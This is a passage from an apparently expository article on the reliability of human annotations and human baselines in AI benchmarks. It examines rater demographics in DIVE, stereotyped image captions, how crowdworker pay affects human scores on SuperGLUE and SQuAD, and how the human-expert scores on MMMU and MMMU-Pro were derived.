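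The paper reports all three differences as statistically significant. Its test adjusts for the raters' other characteristics and the topic of the image, but the description doesn't mention that each person gave about 50 ratings, which aren't independent of each other. A rough check is to treat each person, rather than each rating, as one observation. Suppose raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is large for this scale. The standard error is then about 0.08 for the gap between men and women and 0.13 for the gap between Black and White raters. These gaps, 0.23 and 0.43, are about three times their standard errors, so they are probably real. The age gap of 0.01 is negligible.

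Rastogi and colleagues study combinations of characteristics using the *GRASP* ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, 1.29 for Black raters aged 28–43 and 1.38 for those aged 18–27. Only these three of the 41 published ratios remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. They claim that groups defined by all three characteristics are more cohesive than broad ones, but their tables of this ratio combine at most two characteristics.

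Even the most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18–27, was far from unanimous. Reliability was 0.33 within the group and 0.24 between the group and the other raters. Age and ethnicity therefore help only a little in predicting how someone will rate an image.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated safety reviews. They drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everyone else, repeated this 100 times, and counted the images that the group usually flagged and the others usually passed. Among the 450 images that concern bias, there were 24 to 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. Each image had only about six raters from each ethnic group, so the five ratings came from nearly the same people every time, and the repetition protects less against chance than it seems to.

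The subjects of the images may explain part of the pattern. DIVE's prompts mention Black people disproportionately often, and women nearly twice as often as men. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), demographic effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own identity. Images that mocked the elderly might have produced a larger age gap.

### Careless work or a different view

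Carelessness could also create differences between groups, if one group contained more people who clicked at random. As a check, Rastogi and colleagues gave every rater five harmless images, such as a photograph of a dog. They excluded 20 people who had skipped too many images. They then flagged others for failing the check, finishing in under 20 minutes, writing few comments, contradicting themselves or choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. Reviewers read each flagged person's answers before deciding whether to exclude that person. According to Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025), 70 of the 707 raters were excluded in total.

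The limit on "not harmful" answers is necessary because someone who gives this answer every time passes all five checks. It also flags people who sincerely find most of the images harmless, so the reviewers had to tell sincere answers from insincere ones. The published data include the excluded ratings, so other researchers can test whether the group differences depend on the exclusions.

The agreement scores are better evidence that the differences are real. Random clicking lowers agreement within a group, but the young Black raters, whose ratings differed most from everyone else's, agreed with each other more than any other group in the paper's tables did.

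Raters could also explain their scores. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, analysed the 5,372 comments and found that people often objected to things outside the official categories of bias, violence and sexual content. Some called an image scary because the generator had distorted a face. A harm score can therefore reflect poor image quality, and screening raters will not fix this validity problem. A third of the raters left no comments, so the explanations overrepresent those more inclined to comment.

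### How much demographics explain elsewhere

Studies of text have found weaker demographic effects. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four collections of harmful text with a statistical model that gives each annotator and each item its own baseline, which keeps a few unusually strict annotators from making their whole group seem strict. In the two collections they analysed in full, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In one collection, for example, older and younger annotators differed most at the political extremes.

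Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the 4,309 annotators of another collection into two groups with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both groups. Their method discards small and uncertain effects, so it will miss some real ones, but the result is a good reason to repeat DIVE's comparisons with new raters before relying on any one group difference.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that 92% of the variation in sexism labels came from the tweets being labelled, and the remaining 8% from demographics and random error combined. Differences between annotators could account for a larger share in a dataset of items chosen because people disagree about them, such as DIVE.

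*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports stable preferences across demographic groups. Its 550 raters chose between two actions in a described situation, and all groups chose the action that showed a given trait about equally often. Groups with the same overall rate can still disagree about individual situations, so this is limited evidence that they agree.

### Why kappa can't detect a shared error

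Suppose two annotators label 100 portraits as happy or not happy. Half show women and half show men, and 25 people in each half are actually happy. Both annotators tend to see women as happier than men. They wrongly label the same ten women as happy and the same five men as not happy.

| | Really happy | Happy according to A | Happy according to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 women | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 men | 25 | 20 | 20 |

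The annotators agree on all 100 portraits, so kappa is 1, although each is right on only 85. Two annotators with the same accuracy but independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.49, so kappa is higher for the pair with the shared bias.

Kappa is calculated only from the annotators' labels. If the people in the portraits had felt something else, the labels would still match and kappa would still be 1. The same is true of Krippendorff's alpha and every other measure that uses only the labels.

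If a benchmark uses these as its gold labels, a model that reads every face correctly will score only 85%. A more diverse pool of annotators helps only if some of the groups in it are free of the bias.

Studies of image data have looked for such errors using the visible content of the picture, matched pairs of pictures and measurements of facial muscles.

### Descriptions that go beyond the picture

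Researchers train and test captioning models on Flickr30K, a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions written by crowdworkers. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) gives many examples of descriptions that go beyond what is visible, contrary to what the dataset's users had assumed. In one photograph, a young woman and a bald man with folded arms look at each other. Four of the five descriptions add something that the picture can't show, and two of them describe the man as her boss.

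He sorts such unwarranted inferences into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. For example, workers described people who looked Asian as Chinese or Japanese, and older people near children as their parents. He found these cases by browsing, so the paper doesn't show how common they are.

He counted how often descriptions mention the ethnicity of babies. Among 697 photographs with the word "baby" in a description, he identified 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 black babies. His search found an ethnic label for 5 of the white babies (1%), 3 of the Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the black babies (11%). The numbers are small, but workers seem to have treated white as the default.

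Julia Hockenmaier, who led the Flickr30K project, told Motherboard that she wouldn't be surprised to find stereotypes in some of the captions, although her team had wanted factual descriptions. Stereotypes can affect model scores because common captioning measures reward overlap with the human wording. If annotators wrote "boss", a model's caption can score higher with that word than with "man", even when nothing in the picture shows that the man is a boss.

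### Race in image captions

*Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examined COCO, another widely used collection with five human captions per image. Captions used a racial term for 0.54% of the people who appeared to be Black, 18 times the rate for those who appeared to be white (0.03%).

Captions may also differ because the scenes do. To control for this, the researchers covered the people in each image, paired images of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people by how similar the rest of the image was, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, which left 876 images. They then trained programs to predict which group an image belonged to, with a score on which random guessing gives 50%. A program using the covered images scored 44.7%, no better than guessing, while one using common words from the human captions, excluding racial terms,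 scored 61.8%. Captions of lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive, at 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1.

This matching controls for the background but not for the people's clothes or activities, which the descriptions also covered. Some of the difference in wording may therefore be accurate. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in an earlier experiment, *How Do We Talk about Other People?*, by using photographs of men and women of various races in the same pose and grey T-shirt. They asked crowdworkers for ten descriptive labels, which still often differed with the race and gender of the person pictured.

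The COCO study also tested whether annotators' own race affected how they judged skin colour on a six-point scale. Pairs of annotators from the same racial group differed by 0.870 points on average, and pairs from different groups by 0.857. The workers were 77% white, but these results suggest a more diverse group would have given similar skin-colour labels. The results can't rule out a bias that workers of every race share.

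### Gender and smiles

In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) asked whether annotators label men and women as happy equally often when their faces make the same movements. A standard system for coding facial muscles defines a happy expression by raised cheeks and lifted lip corners. Chen and Joo used software to detect both movements, then compared the labels given to men and women who showed them.

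| Dataset | Origin of the photographs | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, human labels | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The gaps are statistically significant in the three web datasets but not in the laboratory datasets. The pattern was reversed for anger, with men in the web photographs more likely to get that label. RAF-DB has about 40 annotators per image, so if the gap is due to bias, using that many annotators didn't remove it.

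The software detects lifted lip corners correctly about 88% of the time for both genders. Chen and Joo conclude that the gaps must come from the annotators, but equally accurate software can still produce a gap if one gender smiles more often. Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men in a dataset are smiling, that the software is right 88% of the time, and that the annotators never err. Among the faces in which the software detects a smile, 92% of the women and 83% of the men are actually smiling. Perfect annotators would therefore produce a gap of nine points, about as large as the observed gaps. In the laboratory datasets, people pose a set list of expressions, so smiles are about equally common for both genders and this problem mostly disappears.

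Annotator bias is still a plausible explanation for part of the gap, because psychologists have found that observers judge women's faces to be happier than men's even when the smiles are equally intense. The size of the bias in these datasets is uncertain, but experts could measure it better if they coded facial muscle movements by hand.

Models can learn the pattern whatever its cause. Chen and Joo trained a model on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy.

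### Implicit bias and patterns in labels

Psychologists define implicit bias as a tendency to attribute qualities to members of a group before conscious reflection. They try to measure it in individuals, for example by timing how quickly people sort words and faces into categories, but they disagree about how well such tests work.

These image studies found that labels vary with the gender or race of the person in the picture, but none of them measured implicit bias. An unconscious association could cause this variation, but so could an openly held belief, a habit of speech or a deliberate guess about what the requester wants. A worker who writes "boss" may know that it is a guess and think that a livelier caption is better. Chen and Joo suggest unconscious stereotyping as a cause, but they had data only on the labels.

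The remedy for a shared bias depends on its cause. A clear instruction to describe only what is visible may stop deliberate guesses, and the COCO study recommends more explicit instructions. But the same instruction may do little about an association that workers don't notice.

### When to preserve disagreement

Rastogi and colleagues argue that differences between groups carry information that a single gold label destroys. They are right about questions that concern people's reactions. Suppose that a fifth of the annotators are Black, and that 80% of them find an image harmful, compared with 30% of the others. Only 40% of all annotators find it harmful, so a majority vote records the image as harmless. A company that wants to know whom its images will upset would do better to keep the separate figures.

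Many other benchmark questions have the same right answer whoever is asked, such as how many people are in a photograph or what a road sign says. Groups may still score differently on them because they know different things. For example, people who celebrate a festival will recognise it more often in a picture. A diverse pool of annotators makes the right answer easier to find, and benchmark designers have no reason to keep the wrong ones.

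Which approach fits can depend on how the question is worded. "How harmful do you find this?" is about the rater's own reaction, but a survey could check the answer to "How harmful would others find this?", at least if the question names those people. In DIVE, the gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points on the first question and 0.20 on the second. Similarly, a viewer asked whether a person in a photograph looks happy gives an impression, while a viewer asked whether the person was happy may get a fact wrong.

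How a benchmark should treat shared stereotypes also depends on what it tests. Van Miltenburg advises against simply removing them from Flickr30K, because the data would then be less representative of how people describe pictures. That is a good reason to keep them in a test of whether a model can predict human descriptions, but they count as errors in a test of whether captions are accurate.

### What a demographic table can establish

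A table of annotators' demographics lets readers see whether a relevant group is missing and helps another team recruit a similar pool, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. *HPSv3* (2025), a benchmark of people's preferences between generated images, reports that 56% of its annotators are female and 89% are between 18 and 40. It describes them as a balanced and diverse group whose labels capture the preferences of fashion-conscious consumers. The percentages can't show that the labels capture those preferences, but comparing the labels with such consumers' choices could.

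Balancing a sample across demographic groups doesn't make it representative. DIVE has about as many Latinx men over 43 as White women under 28, so its unweighted average doesn't estimate the opinion of the American or British public. Wang and colleagues state that they did not aim for a representative sample. On tests of ability, annotators' education and subject knowledge usually matter more than their gender or ethnicity, and many human baselines for these tests rely on whichever students were available.

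A narrow pool of annotators can make a benchmark look more reliable, because a team that recruits similar people may get a higher kappa without better labels. *Back to the Communities* (2025) had people from several countries judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, both of which consisted of women in the same age range.

To show which images demographic groups rate differently, a study needs enough ratings per image from each group. DIVE's 32 ratings per image provide about six for each ethnic category and only one for each of the 30 demographic combinations. Many benchmarks collect three to five ratings per image in total, which is too few for this comparison, however diverse the annotators are.

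## Whether better-paid crowdworkers score higher

A human baseline depends on how hard people try, and pay may affect that. A worker paid $4 an hour has less reason to read a question twice than one paid $24. If low pay lowers human scores, some claims that AI has passed human level are based on comparing models with people who weren't trying very hard.

### Pay behind the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

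By 2023, models had overtaken the human scores on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE and on both versions of SQuAD, which tests whether a reader can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia article. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos, Declerck and colleagues (2023) traced how researchers had obtained those human scores.

| Task | Hourly pay | Share of test questions that people answered | How the answers became one score |
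|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | $3.60 | 100% | Not given |
| SQuAD1.1 | $9.00 | 100% | One person's answer, compared with other people's |
| SQuAD2.0 | $10.50 | 100% | Majority vote |
| RTE | $17.00 | 17% | Majority vote |
| Six SuperGLUE tasks, including BoolQ | $23.75 | 3% to 100% | Majority vote |
| MultiRC | Not given | 100% | Majority vote |
| WiC | Not given | 21% | Average of individual scores |

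People answered the smallest share of the questions, 3%, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. They answered 100 questions, while the models answered 3,245. People scored 89.0% and the best model scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points, so the model's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance in which questions people were given.

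Benchmarks also differ in how they combine people's answers. Majority votes usually score higher than individuals, so people are at a disadvantage on WiC, where the human score is an average. SQuAD1.1's human score comes from comparing one person's answer with a few others, which probably understates what people can do, as Tedeschi and colleagues note.

Low pay has been suggested as one possible reason why people scored 91.7 on ReCoRD, a reading test, when the best model scored 96.4. This is a conjecture, because nobody gave the same questions to similar workers at different rates. Human scores also don't follow pay closely across the tasks. People did slightly worse on BoolQ at $23.75 an hour than on ReCoRD at $3.60, and models beat people on three of the six best-paid tasks.

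The tasks differ in too many other ways for such comparisons to show much about the effect of pay. The workers paid $23.75 had to score at or above the median in a training round before they could start, whereas ReCoRD required only a good record on earlier jobs. That screening could raise scores even if pay had no effect.

On MultiRC, where people judge several possible answers to a question about a passage, Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that the unknown pay might explain a human error rate of 18.2%. But they also found that its gold labels accept "Mass of the object" as an answer and reject "The object's mass". People who treat the two alike must get one of them wrong, whatever they earn. (The 18.2% isn't strictly an error rate. It is 100 minus an F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers that people found with the share of their chosen answers that were correct.)

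### Experiments that varied pay

Researchers can separate pay from these other differences by assigning it at random. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research published an early experiment that did this with Mechanical Turk workers. The workers sorted shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, into the right order. Watts described the task as quite difficult when traffic is slow, according to The Penn Gazette. Each worker got one of three pay levels and one of three difficulty levels. Better-paid workers did more work but were no more accurate.

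The magazine describes the payment as a bonus for accuracy, but workers earned a fixed amount for each set of pictures they completed. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a higher rate, but not of a reward for accuracy. Mason and Watts also found that workers who earned more thought their work was worth more. Mason and Watts concluded that the higher rate had shifted these workers' idea of fair pay, and so left them no more motivated than workers who earned less.

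In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk to test rewards for accuracy on four tasks. The base pay was $0.50, and some workers could earn another $1 if their work was good enough.

| Task | Workers | Effect of the possible bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1,000 | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
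| Judging whether 20 pairs of images are identical | 800 invited | More pairs judged correctly | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute |
| Reading handwriting | 220 | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear effect | No |

On a 20-question test, 1.3 more correct answers would raise accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, more than the gap between people and the best model on ReCoRD. But the bonus could triple a worker's pay, and a bonus of $0.05 made little difference. The standard workers had to meet to earn the bonus mattered less, as long as it seemed achievable. Workers improved when they had to find 75% of the typos that others had found, but they didn't clearly improve when they had to find 100%.

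Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help on "effort-responsive" tasks, where more effort produces better work. On the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room to improve. On the speech task they got only 75.4%, but people who can't make out an accent may not do better by trying harder. The explanation is plausible, but the study covered only four tasks, and the link between time and quality within each task is only a correlation, since careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

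In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) found that clear instructions had a much larger effect than a bonus. They asked 307 people on Prolific to classify 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. Some participants got detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail. Others got less complete rules or just one general sentence. Within each group, some could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

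Accuracy was 85.6% with the detailed rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general sentence. The bonus was associated with a rise in overall accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but its effect was statistically significant only among people given the detailed rules.

The detailed rules had an advantage partly because a researcher had used the same rules to set the gold labels. Someone given only the general sentence could lose marks for reasonably accepting a ramp without a handrail.

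The size of the bonus relative to base pay is unclear. The instructions listed pay of £4.50 an hour, but elsewhere the paper gives £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, which took 4.68 minutes on average. At the hourly rate, base pay would have been about £0.35 and the bonus more than eight times as large. If £4.50 was instead the payment for the whole study, people earned about £58 an hour before any bonus, so they may have had little reason to try harder for it.

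A much larger experiment found that offering a bonus did not raise accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people on Prolific ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that the form attributed to AI, and participants had to say whether the figure was right. They earned £1.95, and half could earn another £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. Overall accuracy was about 67%. In the same data, a two-point difference between two versions of the form was statistically significant, so any effect of the bonus was probably small.

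Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too low or seemed out of reach. It averaged about 7.5p for each person who could compete for it. Participants probably also lacked knowledge that a few more pence would not have given them. They caught 82% of the errors in which a figure was misspelled, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

### How pay can change a score

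Pay can affect who takes a job. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) explains that lower pay falls below more workers' "reservation wage", the least they would accept for the task. The experiments above mostly rule out this effect by design. For the image pairs, Ho and colleagues recruited people before assigning their pay, so a high offer couldn't attract a different group. A benchmark team that advertises a higher rate may get different workers as well as more effort from each.

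Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, tested whether higher pay attracts more productive data-entry workers. Workers chose between a standard piece rate and a randomly set hourly wage. Herbst then raised some of those who had accepted low hourly offers to the highest wage. They now earned the same as workers who had been offered that wage from the start, so differences in output between the two groups reflected which workers each offer had attracted. A 10% higher offer attracted additional workers whose output was higher by 1.9% of the average. The pattern remained after Herbst accounted for demographics and experience, so a team can't fully replace higher pay by screening for these traits. But Herbst measured output by the value of the work produced, which depends on speed as well as accuracy.

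Pay can also change the human score by changing how many questions each person answers, even if nobody's accuracy changes. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and another 70%. If they answer equally many questions, the average is 80%. If higher pay persuades only the weaker worker to stay longer and answer three times as many questions as the other, the average falls to 75%. Watts described something similar in his experiment, where extra money led people who were doing a bad job to do more of it. A benchmark team can prevent this by limiting the number of questions per person, or by calculating each person's score first and then averaging those scores.

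When people blame low pay for a low score, most mean that workers put less effort into each question. Even a little extra work can affect how people answer. When Beck and colleagues asked some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure, those participants rejected fewer figures. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a study by Yin and Chen in which pay had little effect on workers who were very engaged or not engaged at all, but improved the work of those in between.

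### What a piece rate pays per hour

Most crowdwork pays a fixed amount per task, so the hourly wage depends on speed:

hourly wage = 3,600 × pay per question / seconds per question

The SQuAD1.1 team advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, at $9 an hour. That is 24 seconds and $0.06 per question. Suppose that a worker receives this amount for each question but rereads the passage and takes 48 seconds. The wage is then

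3,600 × 0.06 / 48 = $4.50 an hour

When pay is a flat rate per task, a worker who takes twice as long because they check every answer earns half as much per hour. A paper could truthfully report a target of $9 an hour while its most careful workers earned $4.50. James warns that flat rates therefore reward speed over accuracy, and recommends setting hourly rates from the times people actually take.

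Estimates of how long tasks take can be far off. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which pay based on a pilot was 168% higher than it would have been if based on the actual average time. In another, pay was 16% below the intended minimum wage.

The accuracy people lose by rushing depends on the task. Lim and colleagues showed 30 people photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked them to name the breed. The limit affected accuracy less as viewing time increased. With only ten people per time limit, the result is a rough guide, but it suggests that a piece rate harms accuracy most when it leads people to spend much less time than they need. Mao, Horvitz and colleagues compared volunteers with workers paid under several schemes in a search for planets in telescope data, and found that requesters can use financial incentives to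 trade quality for speed.

Workers paid by the hour earn nothing extra by rushing, but they also have less reason to keep working. In Herbst's experiment, hourly pay reduced the value of workers' output, relative to piece rates, by 8.7% of the average. For a human baseline, slower work may be acceptable if the answers are better, but Herbst's estimate doesn't show whether they were. Piece rates also reward workers who paste the questions into a chatbot, which a later section covers.

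### Fear of rejected work

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject a worker's answers. The worker then earns nothing and loses standing on the platform, which can make it harder to get other jobs. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that even a flat payment partly rewards quality. In their model, workers choose the quality of work that maximises

pay × chance of acceptance + bonus × chance of the bonus − cost of effort

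Suppose a second reading raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. This adds 7.5 cents to the expected pay of a worker who earns $0.50 and 22.5 cents to that of one who earns $1.50. If both want at least 15 cents for the extra effort, only the better-paid worker will do the second reading.

Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment gives this idea some support. Among workers offered no bonus, those guaranteed payment for finding at least one typo found 1.5 fewer typos than those without the guarantee. The guarantee may have removed their fear of rejection, but it may also have suggested that one typo was enough.

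Paying everyone an extra $1, with no conditions attached, led workers to find 1.3 more typos. Ho and colleagues attribute this to fear of rejection too, since workers had more to lose. But the extra dollar also led workers with guaranteed payment to find about 1.5 more typos, as the guarantee reduced the number found by 1.5 at the lower pay and by 1.3 at the higher pay. Fear of rejection alone doesn't easily explain this. Perhaps these workers didn't trust the guarantee, or took the higher pay as a sign that the task deserved more care.

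Ho and colleagues also use their model to reconcile their results with those of Mason and Watts. They suggest that the instructions in the earlier experiment may have shown workers what standard to aim for, so that higher pay gave them no further reason to improve. Nobody has tested this by repeating the picture-sorting task with and without those instructions.

### Fair pay is a separate question

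Lim and colleagues point out that some people do crowdwork full-time and need a decent wage to live on. The ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires at least the minimum wage of the country where the team collecting the data is based. The $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD would be objectionable on these grounds even if every answer had been perfect. Beck and colleagues' finding that a bonus had no effect on accuracy doesn't weaken the case for fair pay either.

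Fair pay also doesn't guarantee careful work. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, a study of how people label emotional tone, paid participants at least the UK minimum wage of £11.44 an hour. Pay was based on a fixed time for each session, and those who took longer received more. But anyone who finished early earned a higher hourly rate, so participants still had some incentive to rush.

Salaried annotators have less reason to hurry. The human answers in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, came from employees of the chip company NVIDIA, who were paid through "standard internal channels". That description makes underpayment unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the employees had targets for speed or accuracy.

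### Which pay details a reader needs

An hourly rate alone is too little information for judging whether pay held a human score down. A paper should also report:

- whether people earned the money per question, per session or per hour, and how long fast and slow workers actually took
- the size of any bonus, the score needed to earn it and the share of people who did
- the grounds for rejecting work, and how much of it the team rejected
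- the pay that workers saw before they accepted, and any screening they had to pass
- the number of questions each person answered

Training may be paid at a different rate from the main task. On RTE, people earned $17 an hour for the main task but only $7.60 for the training used to decide who could take part, and the lower rate might have discouraged some good workers.

Many papers don't fully report what they paid participants. *Incentive-Tuning (2026)*, a review of studies in which people make decisions with help from AI, found that 47 of 88 papers mentioned both base pay and a bonus. The other studies may not have offered a bonus, but readers can't tell when a paper doesn't mention one.

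Even full details can't show what people would have scored at a different rate of pay. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether people who spend longer on the task do better. If they do, a benchmark team could randomly assign two pay rates to part of its sample. With 50 people at each rate and a standard deviation of 10 points between people's scores, the standard error of the difference in mean scores would be 2 points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one on proofreading, but not one as small as the 2-point effect in the study of building entrances.

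## The human score on MMMU, from three students per subject

Pay can change how hard people try, but a human score also depends on how many people took the test and which of their results the researchers report. Both can matter a lot, as in MMMU, one of the best-known tests of AI on images and text, whose human score comes from only three people per subject.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,550 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from music to mechanical engineering. Nearly every question includes an image, such as a chart, a chemical structure or an X-ray, and 94% are multiple choice. The first version of the paper had no human score. The June 2024 version added one from 90 final-year college students, three per subject. The three students in each subject answered the same 30 questions, for 900 questions in all. They could consult their textbooks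 but not search the internet.

The paper calls these students "human experts" and reports scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the medium and 88.6% for the best. The date when models reached "human level" on MMMU therefore depends on which score is used. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2% in September 2024, and the company described it as the first model to be competitive with human experts, though it had passed only the worst score. OpenAI's o3 passed the medium score in April 2025 with 82.9%. GPT-5 reached 84.2% in August 2025, still below the best score. The strongest models have improved a great deal since then, so 84.2% is a lower limit for what they can score now.

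The textbook rule may have helped the students more than the team intended. Yue and colleagues advised the people collecting questions to prefer those with answers in a separate document or at the end of a textbook, to avoid answers that models had already seen. A student with the right textbook could therefore have looked up the answers to some questions.

### How the team ranked the students

The paper refers to "the best human expert", but no student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions. The 88.6% score must combine the results of 30 different people, one from each subject. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose them.

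The MMMU team almost certainly labeled the three students in each subject low, medium and high by their scores on the benchmark's 900 questions. A follow-up benchmark, *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gives slightly adjusted scores for each student on 577 of those questions. In 27 of the 30 subjects, the low student did no better than the medium one, who did no better than the high one. If the labels were unrelated to the results in each subject, only about one subject in six would show this order, plus some ties. If the team had ranked the students in advance, for example by course grades, luck would probably have broken the order in more than three subjects. Three exceptions are unsurprising even if the team sorted by score, because the *MMMU-Pro* table leaves out about a third of the questions.

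This matters because sorting people by their results and then reporting the top result rewards luck as well as ability.

### How much of the spread is luck

For a student who is right 82.6% of the time, the standard error of a score on 30 questions is

√(0.826 × 0.174 / 30) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

Even if the three students in every subject were equally able, their scores would differ by chance. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. Here that distance is 5.9 points.

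| | Worst | Medium | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported scores | 76.2% | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Expected if all students were equally able | 76.7% | 82.6% | 88.5% |

If the students were equally able, luck alone could still produce almost exactly the reported scores. Because the scores are averaged over 30 subjects, the "best" score would usually fall within about two points of 88.5%.

The match doesn't prove that the students were equally able, because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Luck doesn't affect scores on questions that every student gets right or every student gets wrong. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the less the scores of equally able students will vary, and the more of the reported gap must come from real differences in ability. The next table shows this for three invented mixes of questions, each with an average score of 82.6%. The last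 column shows how much students' true abilities would have to vary within a subject to produce the reported gap of 12.4 points between best and worst.

| Mix of questions | Standard error of one student's score | Expected best of three equal students | Standard deviation of ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 6.9 points | 88.5% | 2.4 points |
| 60% that everyone gets right, 40% that students get right 57% of the time | 5.7 points | 87.4% | 4.6 points |
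| 75% that everyone gets right, 25% that students get right 30% of the time | 4.2 points | 86.2% | 6.0 points |

Exam questions vary in difficulty, so the second and third rows are more realistic than the first, and some of the spread is probably real skill. But even in the third row, luck accounts for more than half of the gap between the medium and best scores.

The MMMU team could use the answers it already has to test whether luck produced the whole spread in the students' scores. It could rank the three students in each subject on 15 of their questions, group the students across subjects by rank, and score each group on the other 15. If the spread was all luck, the three groups would score about the same on the second 15.

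Even if luck played no part in the scores, the best of three people would be a modest standard, on average at the 75th percentile of the group they came from. MMMU's stated purpose is to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which a team at Google DeepMind had defined as AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a score on MMMU has no direct link to that percentile.

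The average score of all 90 students is 82.5%. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it is the most useful human score in the data because it uses every student's answers.

### MMMU-Pro estimated its human score

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU. The team removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the image, then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. Finally, it made a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photo, so that a model has to read the text from the picture. The benchmark has 1,730 questions, each in both formats.

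Each step lowered model scores. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original questions, 64.7% after the filtering, 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots. The filtering barely affected human scores. The medium students scored 82.6% on the original 900 questions and 82.1% on the 577 that remained.

That 82.1% comes from real answers, but nobody took the test with ten options or in the screenshot format. Yue and colleagues considered a new study too slow and costly, so they estimated the scores from the old answers. The students had written out how they solved most questions. The team assumed that an answer with written working would stay the same with ten options, and it treated an answer without working as a guess:

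estimated correct answers = correct answers with working + (answers without working / all answers) × answers without working

The estimates are 73.0% for the low students, 80.8% for the medium and 85.4% for the high.

The last part of the formula multiplies the number of guesses by the share of answers that were guesses. It should multiply by the chance of guessing right, which is 10% with ten options. The mistake has little effect because the two percentages happen to be similar. The medium students gave 45 of their 577 answers without working, or 7.8%, so using 10% instead would change the total by about one answer.

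Treating these answers as guesses is also only roughly right. The medium and high students together gave 90 of them, and 32 were correct. That is 36%, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of the students probably knew something they hadn't written down. (For the low students, the counts in the paper's table add up to 625 instead of 577, apparently because it prints one number twice in every row.)

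The assumption about answers with working is more serious. A student who makes an arithmetic slip and gets a result that matches none of four options knows to check the calculation. With ten options, the wrong result is more likely to be on the list. The team also designed the new options to be plausible, and these can mislead even a person who reasons carefully. The real human score with ten options could therefore be several points lower than the estimate. The assumption that people do equally well on screenshots is much safer, since most people can easily read a question from a photo.

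The estimate also covers only a third of the benchmark, because students never saw the other 1,153 questions. Yue and colleagues list the lack of a direct measurement as a limitation, but their main results table labels the estimates "Human Expert" and presents them in the same format as the models' measured scores. In November 2025 Google reported 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.2 points above the medium estimate, but a difference that small is meaningless because the human figure could be off by several points.

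### Closed book and open book on MMVU

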